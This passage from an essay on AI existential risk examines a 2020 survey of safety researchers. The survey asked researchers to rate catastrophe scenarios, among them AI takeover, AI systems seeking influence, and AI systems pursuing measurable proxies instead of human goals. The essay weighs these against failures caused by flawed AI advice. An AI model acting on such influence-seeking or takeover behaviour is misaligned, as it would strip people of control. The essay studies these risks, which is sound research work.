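With these numbers, missed causes are three times as common as missed outcomes. The real ratio is unknown, but the complaint about causes is better supported. AI companies are already having their models do more of the research on which safety assessments depend, whereas there is little sign of governments relying on a language model's estimate for decisions that put millions of lives at risk. People who use a takeover typology could also address the complaint about causes without giving up the typology, by adding a variable that records why people trusted the system.

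### What researchers thought in 2020

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance which scenarios they found most likely, and in 2021 they published a summary as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. They contacted 135 people, mostly at leading organisations in the field, and 75 (56%) replied. The respondents assumed that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and gave the probability of each of five scenarios, plus a category for anything else.

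Three of the scenarios involved AI taking over or people losing influence to it: a single hostile superintelligence, many AI systems that learn to seek influence, and AI systems that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about. The other two were war and deliberate misuse. The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five, and 20% for "other scenarios". The averages were higher, at 15–18% for each of the five and 25% for "other scenarios", because a few people gave very high answers. The median combined probability for the first three scenarios was 50%.

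The survey doesn't support the conclusion that researchers expected half of all AI catastrophes to happen without takeover and that flawed advice could account for much of that half. It had no option for flawed advice, which could contribute to almost any of the scenarios. Case A would go under one of the takeover scenarios. Case B closely matches the war option, which described a war that was immediately caused by deliberate human action and would not have become catastrophic without AI. But a respondent who chose that option might have been thinking of autonomous weapons. Case C would go under "other" if the famine were severe enough to count as existential.

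The share for "other" doesn't measure missing outcomes either. Some respondents described what they had in mind, and at least a few of their descriptions were variations on the takeover scenarios. Most of the rest had no public write-up. Clarke and his co-authors acknowledge that the scenarios were not clearly mutually exclusive and advise readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They also accept that they should have told respondents that the survey combined catastrophes from using too much AI with those from using too little.

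Respondents also disagreed strongly, which the medians don't show. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 77% of respondents gave 5% or less to at least one scenario. Respondents had little confidence in their own answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The probabilities all assume that a catastrophe has happened, so they don't show how likely respondents thought one was.

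The choice of respondents probably affected the results. The 2020 survey went mainly to people who had chosen to work on AI risk, so it doesn't show whether other experts would divide that risk the same way. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* compares the survey with one from 2012–2014, in which people in philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at around 20%, and technical researchers at around 7%. People who find the subject silly may also be less likely to respond.

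It is also old, as the respondents answered two years before ChatGPT's release, when few people had relied on a language model for anything important. Their views had already changed, and 69% said they gave the superintelligence scenario a lower probability than when they entered the field. In a much larger 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how much concern various scenarios deserve, but a level of concern can't be converted into a share of catastrophes. Nobody seems to have asked in a newer survey how often flawed advice would be among the causes.

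Researchers could ask experts two questions about the same imagined catastrophe: whether AI ended up in control, and whether people had relied on flawed AI advice at a decisive point. The answers would replace the invented numbers in the four cells of the table of 100 futures. They would still be opinions about events nobody has observed, but respondents would no longer have to choose between an outcome and its cause.
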